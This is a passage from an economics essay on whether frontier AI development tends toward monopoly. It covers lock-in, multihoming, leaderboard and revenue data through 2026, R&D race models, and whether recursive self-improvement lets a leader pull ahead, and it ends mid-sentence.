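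Switching costs don't tip a market the way network effects can. Suppose that changing supplier would cost a company $1 million, and that it plans five years ahead. Its current supplier can charge up to $200,000 a year more than a competitor would for the same service. But the competitor can do the same to its own customers, and neither has an advantage with a company that hasn't yet chosen. Lock-in therefore preserves a monopoly if one firm has already won most of the customers, but if several firms have equally loyal customers, they may all remain in the market for a long time, competing only weakly.

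The danger is greater when a product learns both from each customer and from all of them together. A customer who expects to stay then wants to choose the supplier that everyone else will choose, because its product will improve fastest. In *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright show that this can happen even if the product is free and customers can leave freely. They think Google search benefits from this, although Bing is only a click away. Yet in a companion article they maintain that data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in.

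Suppliers have a reason to sell cheaply at first because locked-in customers are profitable later. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) argue that alliances such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic are doing this. The alliances compete to build their products into companies' operations while those companies are still choosing suppliers, and Kshirsagar and Chen expect switching costs to keep customers from leaving after prices rise.

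Narayanan and Kapur give the fullest explanation of why AI companies would want to lock customers in. At least three companies have models of similar quality and production cost, and customers can switch easily, so Bertrand competition should push the price of using a model down to its running cost. High volume wouldn't make up for the low margins. Investors may put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering that over five years at a net margin of 5 per cent would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of world output. Airlines have faced this kind of competition for decades and typically keep 2 to 4 per cent of their revenue as profit. Business software companies have earned gross margins of 75 per cent or more, largely because their customers find it hard to leave.

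Narayanan and Kapur expect AI developers to sell products built on their models and to make those products difficult to replace. A customer's stored conversations, documents and procedures accumulate inside the product. Multi-year contracts and prepaid credits add a financial penalty for leaving. Staff get used to one product and may forget how to work without it. Some people also grow attached to a model's personality, and such attachment led to protests that forced OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. The extreme case is an agent sold as a digital worker, such as Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026. An agent that works with every team would accumulate knowledge about the company that no employee had written down. The company would be unable to replace the agent unless it could transfer that knowledge.

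Their argument may overstate how interchangeable models are today. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) analysed business use of models through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace offering many models. Open-source models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar test scores, yet they consistently supplied less than 30 per cent of the text that customers bought. Either the scores don't measure some qualities that customers care about, or something else keeps customers from switching. In both cases, developers have more power over prices than Bertrand's argument implies.

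Narayanan and Kapur also question how long some of the new barriers will last. Much of the data that would tie a customer to an AI developer is in older systems run by companies such as Salesforce and SAP. Experienced buyers will insist on being able to take their data with them, and regulators can easily spot a restrictive contract. A capable agent might also do much of the work of moving to a competitor by converting files and rewriting the software that connects them.

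Established technology companies may find it easier to lock in customers than the developers of the leading models do. Microsoft can put an assistant into office software that its customers already pay for, which makes the assistant appear free. Colville (2026) applies the point to consumers in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents since the middle of 2026. Colville counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products, from phones and browsers to email and maps, that can support the company's own assistant. If one agent handled most of a person's shopping, news and messages, the company that owned it could charge merchants for access and favour its partners.

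But six companies entering within months does not look like the start of a monopoly, and Colville's warning covers a small group of dominant firms as well as a single one. The count of products measures how many ways a company can promote its agent, not how many people would find it hard to leave. ICLE, a research centre that often opposes new competition rules, argues that regulators shouldn't mechanically apply their view of the older technology giants to AI assistants. On present evidence, personal agents are the AI product most likely to combine switching costs with indirect network effects, but they are too new for anyone to have measured either.

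### Customers with several suppliers

In both Arthur's analysis and Katz and Shapiro's, each customer takes one product. Many AI customers take more than one, a practice economists call multihoming. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using several models in a given month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent in mid-2025. But most of these firms concentrated more than 90 per cent of their use on a single model. The researchers took this as a sign that firms were experimenting with other models rather than relying on them.

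The figures could understate or overstate how many firms use more than one developer. The firm-level records came from Azure, which sold no Anthropic models during the period, so a firm that used OpenAI's models there and bought Claude elsewhere could look like a customer of one supplier. But a firm that used two OpenAI models would count as a user of several models even though it depended on only one developer.

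Industry surveys suggest that customers keep their existing suppliers while adding new ones. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a finding that 11 per cent of corporate teams changed model provider in a year, while 66 per cent moved to a newer model from a provider they already had. So few teams might leave because switching is hard, or because it is pointless when their current supplier's next model will soon match a competitor's latest release.

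OpenRouter gives customers hundreds of models through one connection, so switching is technically easy. Even among these customers, *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process), found that price alone explained little about which models people used. It reported that the first model to solve a problem well tends to keep the customers with that problem, as they build their habits and procedures around it. Different models can keep different groups of customers in this way, so customer loyalty need not lead to a single winner.

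Even light use of a second supplier makes it easier to leave the first. A firm that sends 5 per cent of its requests elsewhere has already signed the contract, checked the security and connected the software, so it can move the other 95 per cent much more easily than a firm starting from nothing. It would find it harder to replace an agent that had spent two years learning how its staff work, unless the second supplier's agent had been learning during that time too.

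## What has happened in the market for frontier models

Korinek and Vipra wrote in the first draft of their paper that in September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model on sale, and OpenAI had most of the market. By November 2024, when they revised the paper, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and several of those models were free for anyone to download. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, reached third place within 17 months.

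Their ranking came from LMSYS, a leaderboard on which people judge which of two models gave the better answer. It rates models the way chess federations rate players, so a model D points ahead should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). OpenAI's best model scored 1340, Google's 1303, xAI's 1290 and Anthropic's 1286. OpenAI's model therefore had a 55 per cent chance of beating Google's and a 71 per cent chance of beating the original GPT-4, which scored 1186. The top score had risen by 154 points in 20 months, while only 54 points separated the top four companies' best models.

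OpenAI's technical lead had almost disappeared by late 2024. If high fixed costs or customer lock-in had been producing a single supplier, that lead would have grown with each generation of models, and OpenAI could have charged more without losing customers. But OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than anyone else, and lock-in could have preserved that advantage even after rivals matched the technology.

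### Who leads, and for how long

GPT-4 spent about a year at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the next longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model changed 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. These figures are for models, so some of the changes may be a company replacing its own leading model.

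But companies have also overtaken each other. On the Intelligence Index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI was narrowly first in January 2026 (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*). Anthropic led by about five points in June, and OpenAI drew level in September. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was leading by November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with a score of 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then took second place at about 62, with Gemini third at 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

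Other tests have put OpenAI first instead. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's model scores 166 on Epoch's index, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, though Anthropic's model is better at software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also ranks OpenAI first, on a test of high-value work such as chip design and trading. No company has much of a lead, since which one is ahead depends on the test.

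### How far behind the followers are

The developers of open-weight models, most of them Chinese, follow the leaders most closely on price and often on quality. If the leaders' advantage were compounding, these followers would take longer and longer to match each new model. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The lag had been slightly shorter in October 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the lag had shrunk. It estimated six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven by mid-2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged in May 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out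 that the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap.

The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train a model on public questions or similar ones, which raises its score more than its general ability. The private tests are therefore probably the better guide.

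The measured lag between open-weight and closed models also depends on the date of the comparison, because an open-weight model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. The engineer Sebastian Raschka records how old a closed model's score is when an open-weight model first equals it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, equalled a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, as Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

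The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If the frontier advances 2 points a month, a follower four months behind trails by 8 points. If progress speeds up to 3 points a month, the same four-month lag becomes 12 points.

Chinese developers may now be losing ground. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November that their lag might grow to nine months, because the United States had restricted their access to rented chips in other Asian countries and American developers had made distillation harder. At the time, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2. In June, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) had shown eight developers within ten points of the leader, four of them Chinese. But Artificial Analysis changed its tests between June and November, and Raschka's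 index, which keeps the same tests, shows a lag of only three months. Even a nine-month lag would be shorter than the year that well-funded American companies took to overtake GPT-4.

### Revenue

Customers were less loyal to OpenAI than its early lead suggested. Citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* puts the company's revenue at $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025, nearly three times as much. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $33.24 billion. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, but Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* relays reports that it took in $22.4 billion over the same period.

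| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13.0 billion | $4.6 billion | 26% |
| First half of 2026 | $12.4 billion | $16.2 billion | 57% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | $12.6 billion | $19.8 billion | 61% |

The last row is based on two full-year forecasts reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. The lead bank on Anthropic's IPO forecasts $53 billion for Anthropic, and OpenAI forecasts $35 billion for itself. If both forecasts are right, Anthropic's share will stop growing.

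Anthropic and OpenAI count sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic records revenue of $100 and OpenAI records $80. This exaggerates Anthropic's lead but is unlikely to account for all of it. Restating Anthropic's third-quarter revenue using OpenAI's method would close the gap only if cloud companies kept 41 per cent of the total.

Anthropic's rise is the closest example so far of one company pulling far ahead of its competitors. But Anthropic had to overtake OpenAI, which had the best-known product, and that is hard to reconcile with strong lock-in. ChatGPT is still the most popular chatbot, but Anthropic passed OpenAI by selling coding agents to businesses, a market that barely existed two years earlier. OpenAI has since offered discounts meant to undercut Anthropic, and OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled between the second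 and third quarters.

Which developers lead the market depends on whether their share is measured in tokens or revenue. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, says that the number of tokens a company sells is a better measure than its revenue, and that OpenAI's share of tokens is growing. Chinese developers also do well on that measure. Customers of the marketplace OpenRouter used the top American and Chinese developers' models about equally in May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. In June the American total rose by two-thirds and the Chinese total tripled, which would give the Chinese developers about 64 per cent of the combined use. But Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a finding that closed models took 96 per cent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and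 September 2025. Revenue matters because it pays for the next training run.

### Prices

The price of any fixed level of capability has fallen quickly. Korinek and Vipra found that the cost of generating a given amount of output with OpenAI's models fell by 92 per cent in less than 20 months after GPT-4's release, while the output improved. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, matched Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40 per cent of the cost. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two new models, matched Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. If both comparisons hold despite changes to the index, a customer in November could buy the performance of September's best models for about 6 per cent of what Anthropic had charged.

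The newest models have meanwhile become more expensive. Claude Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Anthropic's previous best model and scored 5.7 per cent higher, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. OpenAI charged two and a half times as much for GPT-6 Astra as for its predecessor, then took 20 per cent off the price of the next version ten weeks later. A developer can evidently charge much more for a slightly better model, but only for a short time.

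Prices are lowest where several companies sell the same model. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for one of its open-weight models in July 2026, while another company offered the same model for $0.18. This competition is close to Bertrand's case of identical products. Across different models, the average cost of a task in Artificial Analysis's tests ranged from $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model to $2.75 with Claude Fable.

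Low prices could still precede monopoly, as they did with the early digital platforms. In mid-2026 the leading American developers began offering discounts of up to 75 per cent. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* interprets such a price war as a bet on later monopoly profits. The bet has not paid off so far. Every company that has led on quality has had to cut its prices or release a better model within months.

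### Fierce competition or two giants

Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, wrote that the leading edge of AI had "become fiercely competitive" rather than consolidating as many industries do. The economics writer Noah Smith quotes him in an April 2026 Noahpinion article, *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*. Smith had thought much the same the previous December, when he wondered whether AI would be as unprofitable as airlines or solar power. By April, coding agents had changed his mind, and he saw two giants, Anthropic and OpenAI, pulling away while Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up.

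Smith also gave a reason why the leaders might stay profitable. In most work a slightly better model is worth only slightly more, but in a contest it can decide who wins. Suppose that a successful attack would cost a bank $1 billion, and that using the best model instead of the second-best lowers the chance of one by 1 percentage point. The bank should pay up to $10 million extra for the best model. Its attackers face a similar choice, so neither side can safely save money by using a weaker model. Smith expected the same in trading, litigation, fraud prevention and advertising.

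Some later evidence supports him. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in hacking and computer security, compared with four months on the general index in May. Followers are further behind in a field where buyers have the most reason to want the best model. OpenAI sells access to its specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved customers. The model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox.

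But Smith's argument explains why the best model earns a premium, not why the same company should always have it. A bank that needs the strongest available defence will change supplier whenever the ranking changes, or pay for two. The premium also gives other wealthy companies a reason to keep trying. Since Smith wrote, Google has been at the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and by November only Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had models that offered the lowest cost for their level of performance. xAI entered the top three in 17 months but didn't keep its place. It was eight points behind the leader in June, and it is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

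New companies keep entering the market below the frontier. In November Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, and Baidu, the Chinese search company, released low-cost models, and Baidu published its model's parameters. Furman was right that several companies can reach the frontier, though two of them earn much more from it than the other specialised developers do, as Smith said.

### What a crash could change

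Competition has not reduced the number of companies, but a financial crash might. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. American railway companies built lines far ahead of demand, largely with borrowed money, and many failed after the Panic of 1873. AI spending may be larger relative to the economy than railway spending was. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate that American spending on data centres will average 3.63 per cent of national output a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with 2.24 per cent for the railways between 1870 and 1890.

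By late November 2026, chip stocks were about 40 per cent below their June peak, and Anthropic's shares had fallen below the price at which it had just sold them, according to Fat Tail Daily's *Off the Rails* (2026). A developer with no other business needs investors to fund its next model, whereas Google and Microsoft can use their profits from advertising and software. In a crash, they could buy a failed developer's data centres for much less than it had spent on them, and hire its researchers. The richest companies would then survive, whether or not they had the best models.

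But a crash would also hurt the likely buyers, because they own parts of the developers they might absorb. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, for example, added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026 (Sharma 2026, *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*). People would still have the open-weight models they had already downloaded. If the survivors cut their research budgets, the frontier would advance more slowly and be easier to reach.

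The outcome depends on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one, whether it comes through a crash or through ordinary competition. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) combines these two factors into four scenarios.

| | Little capital needed | A lot of capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Models are interchangeable | Generic AI: many developers sell cheap models, as manufacturers do with drugs whose patents have expired | Brent Crude AI: a few very large companies sell a uniform product, like oil |
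| Models differ | Specialized Frontiers: different companies lead in different fields, helped by private data | Big AI: a few companies stay ahead because each generation costs more than the last |

The market of late 2026 has features of all four scenarios. Models a few months old resemble generic drugs, the newest ones sell at the premiums expected under Big AI, and Anthropic's strength in programming and OpenAI's in mathematics hint at specialised frontiers. Gahntz thinks only Big AI would justify the leading developers' valuations, and even then he expects them to earn the profits of an oligopoly, a market with a few sellers. The suppliers of chips and computing power do well in every scenario, so model development may not be the most concentrated part of the industry.

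### Shared owners and unreleased models

The number of developers can overstate how hard they compete. Google's Gemini competes with Anthropic's Claude, but Google also owns part of Anthropic. Microsoft, OpenAI's main early investor, agreed along with Google and Nvidia to buy shares in Anthropic when Anthropic went public. A company that owns a tenth of a competitor gains less from taking that competitor's customers. The new shares carry no votes, which limits the investors' control over Anthropic but not their interest in its profits.

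A larger gap in the evidence is that rankings cover only models outsiders can test, so they omit those that developers keep for their own use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. It put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale in June. Epoch AI's database also lists an unreleased mathematical system from Google DeepMind without a score. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch cautions that the true distance between open and closed developers may be more than four months because of such models.

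The error could be large. If a leader uses a new model privately for six months before selling it, and a follower that releases its models immediately matches it four months after it goes on sale, the measured lag is four months but the real one is ten. The ranking of the leaders would also be wrong if one of them held its models back for longer than the others. The difference wouldn't show up in revenue, because a company has no sales from a model that only its own researchers use.

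## Races for a single prize

Companies that lose the lead keep paying to develop frontier models, partly because second or third place still brings in customers. They might give up if only the first to reach some goal earned anything. Economists have modelled races of this kind since the 1960s, mostly with patents in mind, and disagree about whether the leader pulls away or the others catch up.

### The all-pay contest

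In an all-pay contest, every competitor pays but only the winner gets the prize. Research often works this way, because a laboratory that comes second can't recover what it spent on chips and salaries. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, analysed the simplest version, in which rivals secretly choose how much to spend and the highest spender wins.

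Suppose two firms value the prize at 100 and 60. The weaker firm will never spend more than 60, so the stronger could guarantee a win by spending just over 60. But if it always did so, the weaker firm would spend nothing, and the stronger would be wasting its money. In equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its behaviour, both firms therefore randomise. The stronger firm picks a figure at random between 0 and 60. The weaker firm spends nothing 40 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random from the same range.

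If the stronger firm spends x, it wins with probability (40 + x)/100. That chance is worth 40 + x, so the firm expects to gain 40 whatever x is. If the weaker firm spends x, it wins with probability x/60. That chance is worth x, so the firm expects to gain nothing. Overall, the stronger firm wins 70 per cent of the time. The uneven race also reduces total spending. The two firms spend 48 between them on average, whereas two firms that both valued the prize at 100 would spend 100, its entire value.

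A third firm that valued the prize at 50 would stay out. Siegel (2008) showed in *All-Pay Contests* that the number of contestants who expect a profit normally equals the number of prizes. With two equal prizes, firms that value them at 100, 60 and 50 expect to gain 50, 10 and nothing. Siegel's model also allows for head starts. If the weaker firm in the first example had already done work that would cost the stronger firm 100 to match, the stronger firm would not try, and the weaker firm would win without spending any more.

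### A race for AGI

Naudé and a fellow economist, Nicola Dimitri, applied this kind of model to AGI. In their version, extra spending improves a team's chances but never guarantees success. With two teams, the chance that team i wins is

aᵢxᵢ/(bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ)

Here x is a team's spending, a is the highest chance of success its technology allows, and b measures the difficulty of the research. All the teams may fail. Each team tries to maximize its chance of winning without expecting a net loss.

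Suppose AGI is worth $200 billion to the winner, b is $20 billion for both teams, and a is 40 per cent for the stronger team and 30 per cent for the weaker. The stronger team can spend up to $60 billion without expecting a loss, because that much spending gives it a 30 per cent chance of winning the $200 billion. If it spends that much, the weaker team would expect to recover less than 75 cents of every dollar it spent, so it stays out. With more teams, still only the most competitive enters, unless several are exactly equal.

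This result depends on the stronger team being willing to give up all its expected profit for a better chance of winning. If it maximised profit instead, it would spend only $20 billion when unopposed, and the weaker team would enter. The stronger team would then spend $15 billion and the weaker $25 billion, giving the weaker team a 12.5 per cent chance of winning and the stronger team 10 per cent. The prediction of a single entrant therefore fits a company that wants AGI at almost any price better than one that wants a return for its shareholders.

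Naudé and Dimitri also considered an intermediate prize for an advanced AI that falls short of dominance. If this prize is worth $50 billion and the stronger team's highest chance of ending up with it is 40 per cent, the team raises its spending to $80 billion, and its chance of reaching AGI rises from 30 to 32 per cent. Naudé and Dimitri proposed that governments offer such prizes through public procurement, which would let them set conditions, but conceded that faster progress would make public control more urgent. They also proposed taxing a dangerous AGI. In the example without a second prize, a 75 per cent tax would make the stronger team give up.

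AI developers already earn an intermediate prize by selling the models they build along the way. But several companies have reached the frontier, whereas the economic model allows only one to do so unless its rivals are exactly equal to it.

### Incumbents and challengers

A company that already dominates a market may have less reason to innovate than an outsider. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year and a new product would earn $15 billion. The monopolist would gain only $5 billion by introducing it, because it would lose the old product's profits. An outsider whose product made the old one obsolete would gain the full $15 billion. Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and economists now call it the replacement effect. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the field, Gilbert (2006) notes that Arrow's monopolist faces no threat from anyone else's invention.

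In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery added the threat of competition from the outsider. Suppose the outsider's product would compete with the old one, leaving the outsider with $7 billion a year and the former monopolist with $4 billion. The outsider will pay up to $7 billion for each year of the patent, and the monopolist up to $11 billion, the difference between earning $15 billion alone and $4 billion in competition. The monopolist outbids the outsider because a monopoly earns more than two competitors do together. Such pre-emption could preserve one company's monopoly through many rounds of innovation.

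But preemption works only if the highest spender is certain to win, the patent excludes everybody else, and there is no other way into the market. Salant (1982) argued in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that if a patent can be sold, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race to patent. The entrant could then sell the patent to the monopolist, so the market might still end up with one supplier. AI lacks the exclusive patent, so a leader that outspent one laboratory would still face others that use published methods or distill the leader's models.

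Jennifer Reinganum replaced the assumption of certainty with a model in which spending raises the chance of a discovery in any given month but never guarantees one. A firm's gain from succeeding sooner is the value of winning minus the value of its present position. If winning is worth 150, and the present position is worth 30 for a challenger and 90 for the incumbent, the challenger gains 120 and the incumbent 60. The incumbent has less reason to hurry because it earns money while it waits. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1984), she concluded that the incumbent invests less than a challenger and wins less than half the time. In a later version with many challengers and a series of innovations, each leader again invests less than any of its challengers.

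Her result is strongest when the new product makes the old one worthless. Gilbert points out that if the two products are close substitutes, an incumbent may invest more than twice as much as an entrant, even under uncertainty. AI partly fits both cases, because a new model quickly takes over the most demanding work while older, cheaper models keep many customers.

### Whether followers give up

A follower may drop out even when it could still win. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, models a race in which firms can advance one step at a time or pay more to advance two. Suppose the prize is 100, a single step costs 5, a double step costs 20, and two firms are level with four steps to go. Each takes double steps, spends 40 and expects to gain 10. If one falls two steps behind, it quits because the leader can always respond in time.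 The leader then slows to single steps because it has no rival.

In another of their examples, even the smallest head start makes a rival quit. A follower can stay in the race if it has a chance of leapfrogging, or jumping into the lead, through a lucky breakthrough or progress the leader didn't see. Gilbert also describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a leader with a large stock of knowledge relies on it and cuts its spending, while the follower spends more and closes the gap.

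Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found that the gap between two firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined payoff. A simplified example that ignores the cost of research shows why.

| Lead | Leader's profit | Follower's profit | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| One step | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Two steps | 15 | 0 | 15 |

When the lead is one step, the leader earns 15 if it moves further ahead and 4 if the follower draws level, so it has 11 at stake. The follower has only 4 at stake, so the leader works harder and the gap tends to grow. If level firms earned 8 each instead of 4, the leader would have 7 at stake and the follower 8, and the gap would tend to close.

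Under Bertrand competition, firms that are level in the race earn little profit, so interchangeable AI models would give the leader more reason to pull away. If the models had different strengths, followers would have more reason to catch up. But Budd and his colleagues found cases in which the cost of effort makes the follower work harder, even though every other influence favours the leader.

The gap between leader and follower can also grow when combined profits stay the same. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, Cabral (2000) gave each firm a fixed research budget and a choice between two methods. A follower that uses the leader's method never catches up, because the two firms succeed and fail together. It therefore gambles more often on the other method, even if that method is slightly less promising, and on average falls further behind. The argument holds only if the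 two methods are almost equally good, and Cabral doubted that it would extend to more than two competitors.

Evidence from real firms suggests that those behind tend to try to catch up. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites several studies which found that challengers had stronger incentives to innovate than firms defending a lead. People in laboratory races behave similarly. In a game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Whoever has made more progress at the end wins 100 points, but a winner who took risks may lose everything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those ahead. The players who were behind did not give up, although continuing required far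 less of them than it does of an AI company.

### Races with a shared danger

Recent models add the possibility that the race itself causes a catastrophe. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), firms may rush to deploy AGI even when they expect to lose by it. Suppose that if any firm deploys AGI, every firm expects to lose 100, but the first to deploy also gains 80. A firm that goes first expects to lose 20 overall, but if it waits and a rival goes first, it expects to lose 100. The expected loss from the catastrophe is the same in both cases, so only the prize affects the choice. If the firms agreed to split the 80 equally, no firm would gain by going first.

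Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much of the race's speed comes from the prize. In the paper's model, three laboratories decide how much computing power to devote to research during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. That period lasts 18 months when the laboratories race and would last 69 under a common rule that served their joint interests. Impatience and each laboratory's disregard for the danger it imposes on the others explain only a small part of the incentive to race that fast, so the rest has to come from the contest for the prize.

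Gan assumed the racing speed, however, and set the strength of the contest to produce it. The model therefore shows only how strong the prize would have to be for laboratories to race that fast. Its 18 months and 75 per cent chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Two other results matter more for winner-take-all claims. Adding laboratories makes each one race harder, whereas in Naudé and Dimitri's model the best team keeps the others out. If every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule.

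Companies may race even without a single prize. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose profits rise with their own technology and fall with their rival's. Each has reason to continue while another month's progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the monthly chance of disaster. If a month's progress adds 3 per cent to profits, the firms stop by the time the chance of disaster reaches 3 per cent a month, provided each sees at once when the other stops. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes.

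*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) similarly finds that a longer delay between building a model and deploying it gives a firm more reason to break an agreement to slow down, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### A lasting prize or a few months of sales

The value of winning an AI race depends on how long the winner keeps the prize. Suppose the best model earns an extra $1 billion a month. Being first is worth $3 billion if a rival catches up after three months, and $120 billion, at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, if nobody ever does. The loser can enter the next race on nearly equal terms if the win was short-lived, but has nothing left to compete for if it was permanent.

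Leads in the market for frontier models have so far been short-lived. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) likewise argues that leads in AI disappear faster than talk of an arms race implies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the opposing view, that once AI systems do most AI research, any gap can only grow. Today's short leads don't refute this view, because it concerns what happens after AI systems take over most of the research. Heavy spending doesn't confirm it either, because companies that expect a lasting prize will race for it whether or not it exists.

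A simple equation from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows what would have to change. If G is the leader's lead, it changes each month by

ν − a − δG

where ν is the leader's progress, a is the follower's own progress, and δ is the share of the gap that spillovers close. Suppose the leader gains 2 points a month, the follower gains 1.2 by itself, and spillovers close a tenth of the gap. The lead then settles at 8 points. A lead of 20 would shrink to that level, and a lead of 4 would grow to it. So a leader can be permanently faster than its follower and still never get more than a few months ahead. For the lead to keep growing, the leader's own research would have to speed up as it got further ahead, by more than 0.1 points a month for every extra point of lead.

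## Whether a self-improving project can outpace everyone else

AI that does AI research could help a leading project pull ahead of its competitors through recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement speeds up the next. This would produce a local takeoff only if that project sped up far more than everyone else.

### How a small lead can grow

Let A be the level of a developer's technology, and suppose that it improves at the rate

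dA/dt = A^(1+p)

The exponent p measures how the technology's current level affects its percentage growth rate. If p is 0, the technology improves by the same percentage each year. If p is below 0, the percentage falls as the technology gets better, and if p is above 0, it rises.

Now suppose that a leader starts at 1.1 and a follower at 1.0, and that both obey this law. When p is 0, the leader stays 10 per cent ahead for ever. When p is −0.5, its proportional lead shrinks to less than 2 per cent by t = 10. When p is 1, the solution is

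A(t) = 1/(1/A₀ − t)

where A₀ is the starting level. At t = 0.9 the leader has reached 110 and the follower only 10. A 10 per cent lead has become an elevenfold one.

The lead in time hasn't changed. The follower reaches every level about 0.09 units of time after the leader, or 33 days if the unit is a year, but that delay leaves a much larger gap between them once the curve is steep. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail the frontier by a fairly steady four months. This is weak evidence against compounding, because a rival that copied nothing could also stay a constant number of months behind.

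If p is 1, the formula gives the leader an infinite level at t = 0.91, so it must stop applying before then. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that the feedback takes time, because someone has to design, train and deploy each new system before it can help build the next. He calls this delay the generation time and shows that growth can't become infinite by any fixed date unless the delay shrinks towards zero. But the gap between developers can still grow enormously without infinite growth. Suppose each generation adds the square of the current level, so that a developer goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. A leader one generation ahead is first 2 times as good as its follower, then 3, 7 and 43 times. Ord therefore expects self-improvement to make winner-take-all outcomes more likely, even when the nearest rival is only a few months behind.

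Copying works in the other direction. Let B be the follower's level, and suppose that it also closes the gap at a rate δ. With p equal to 1, the follower improves at the rate

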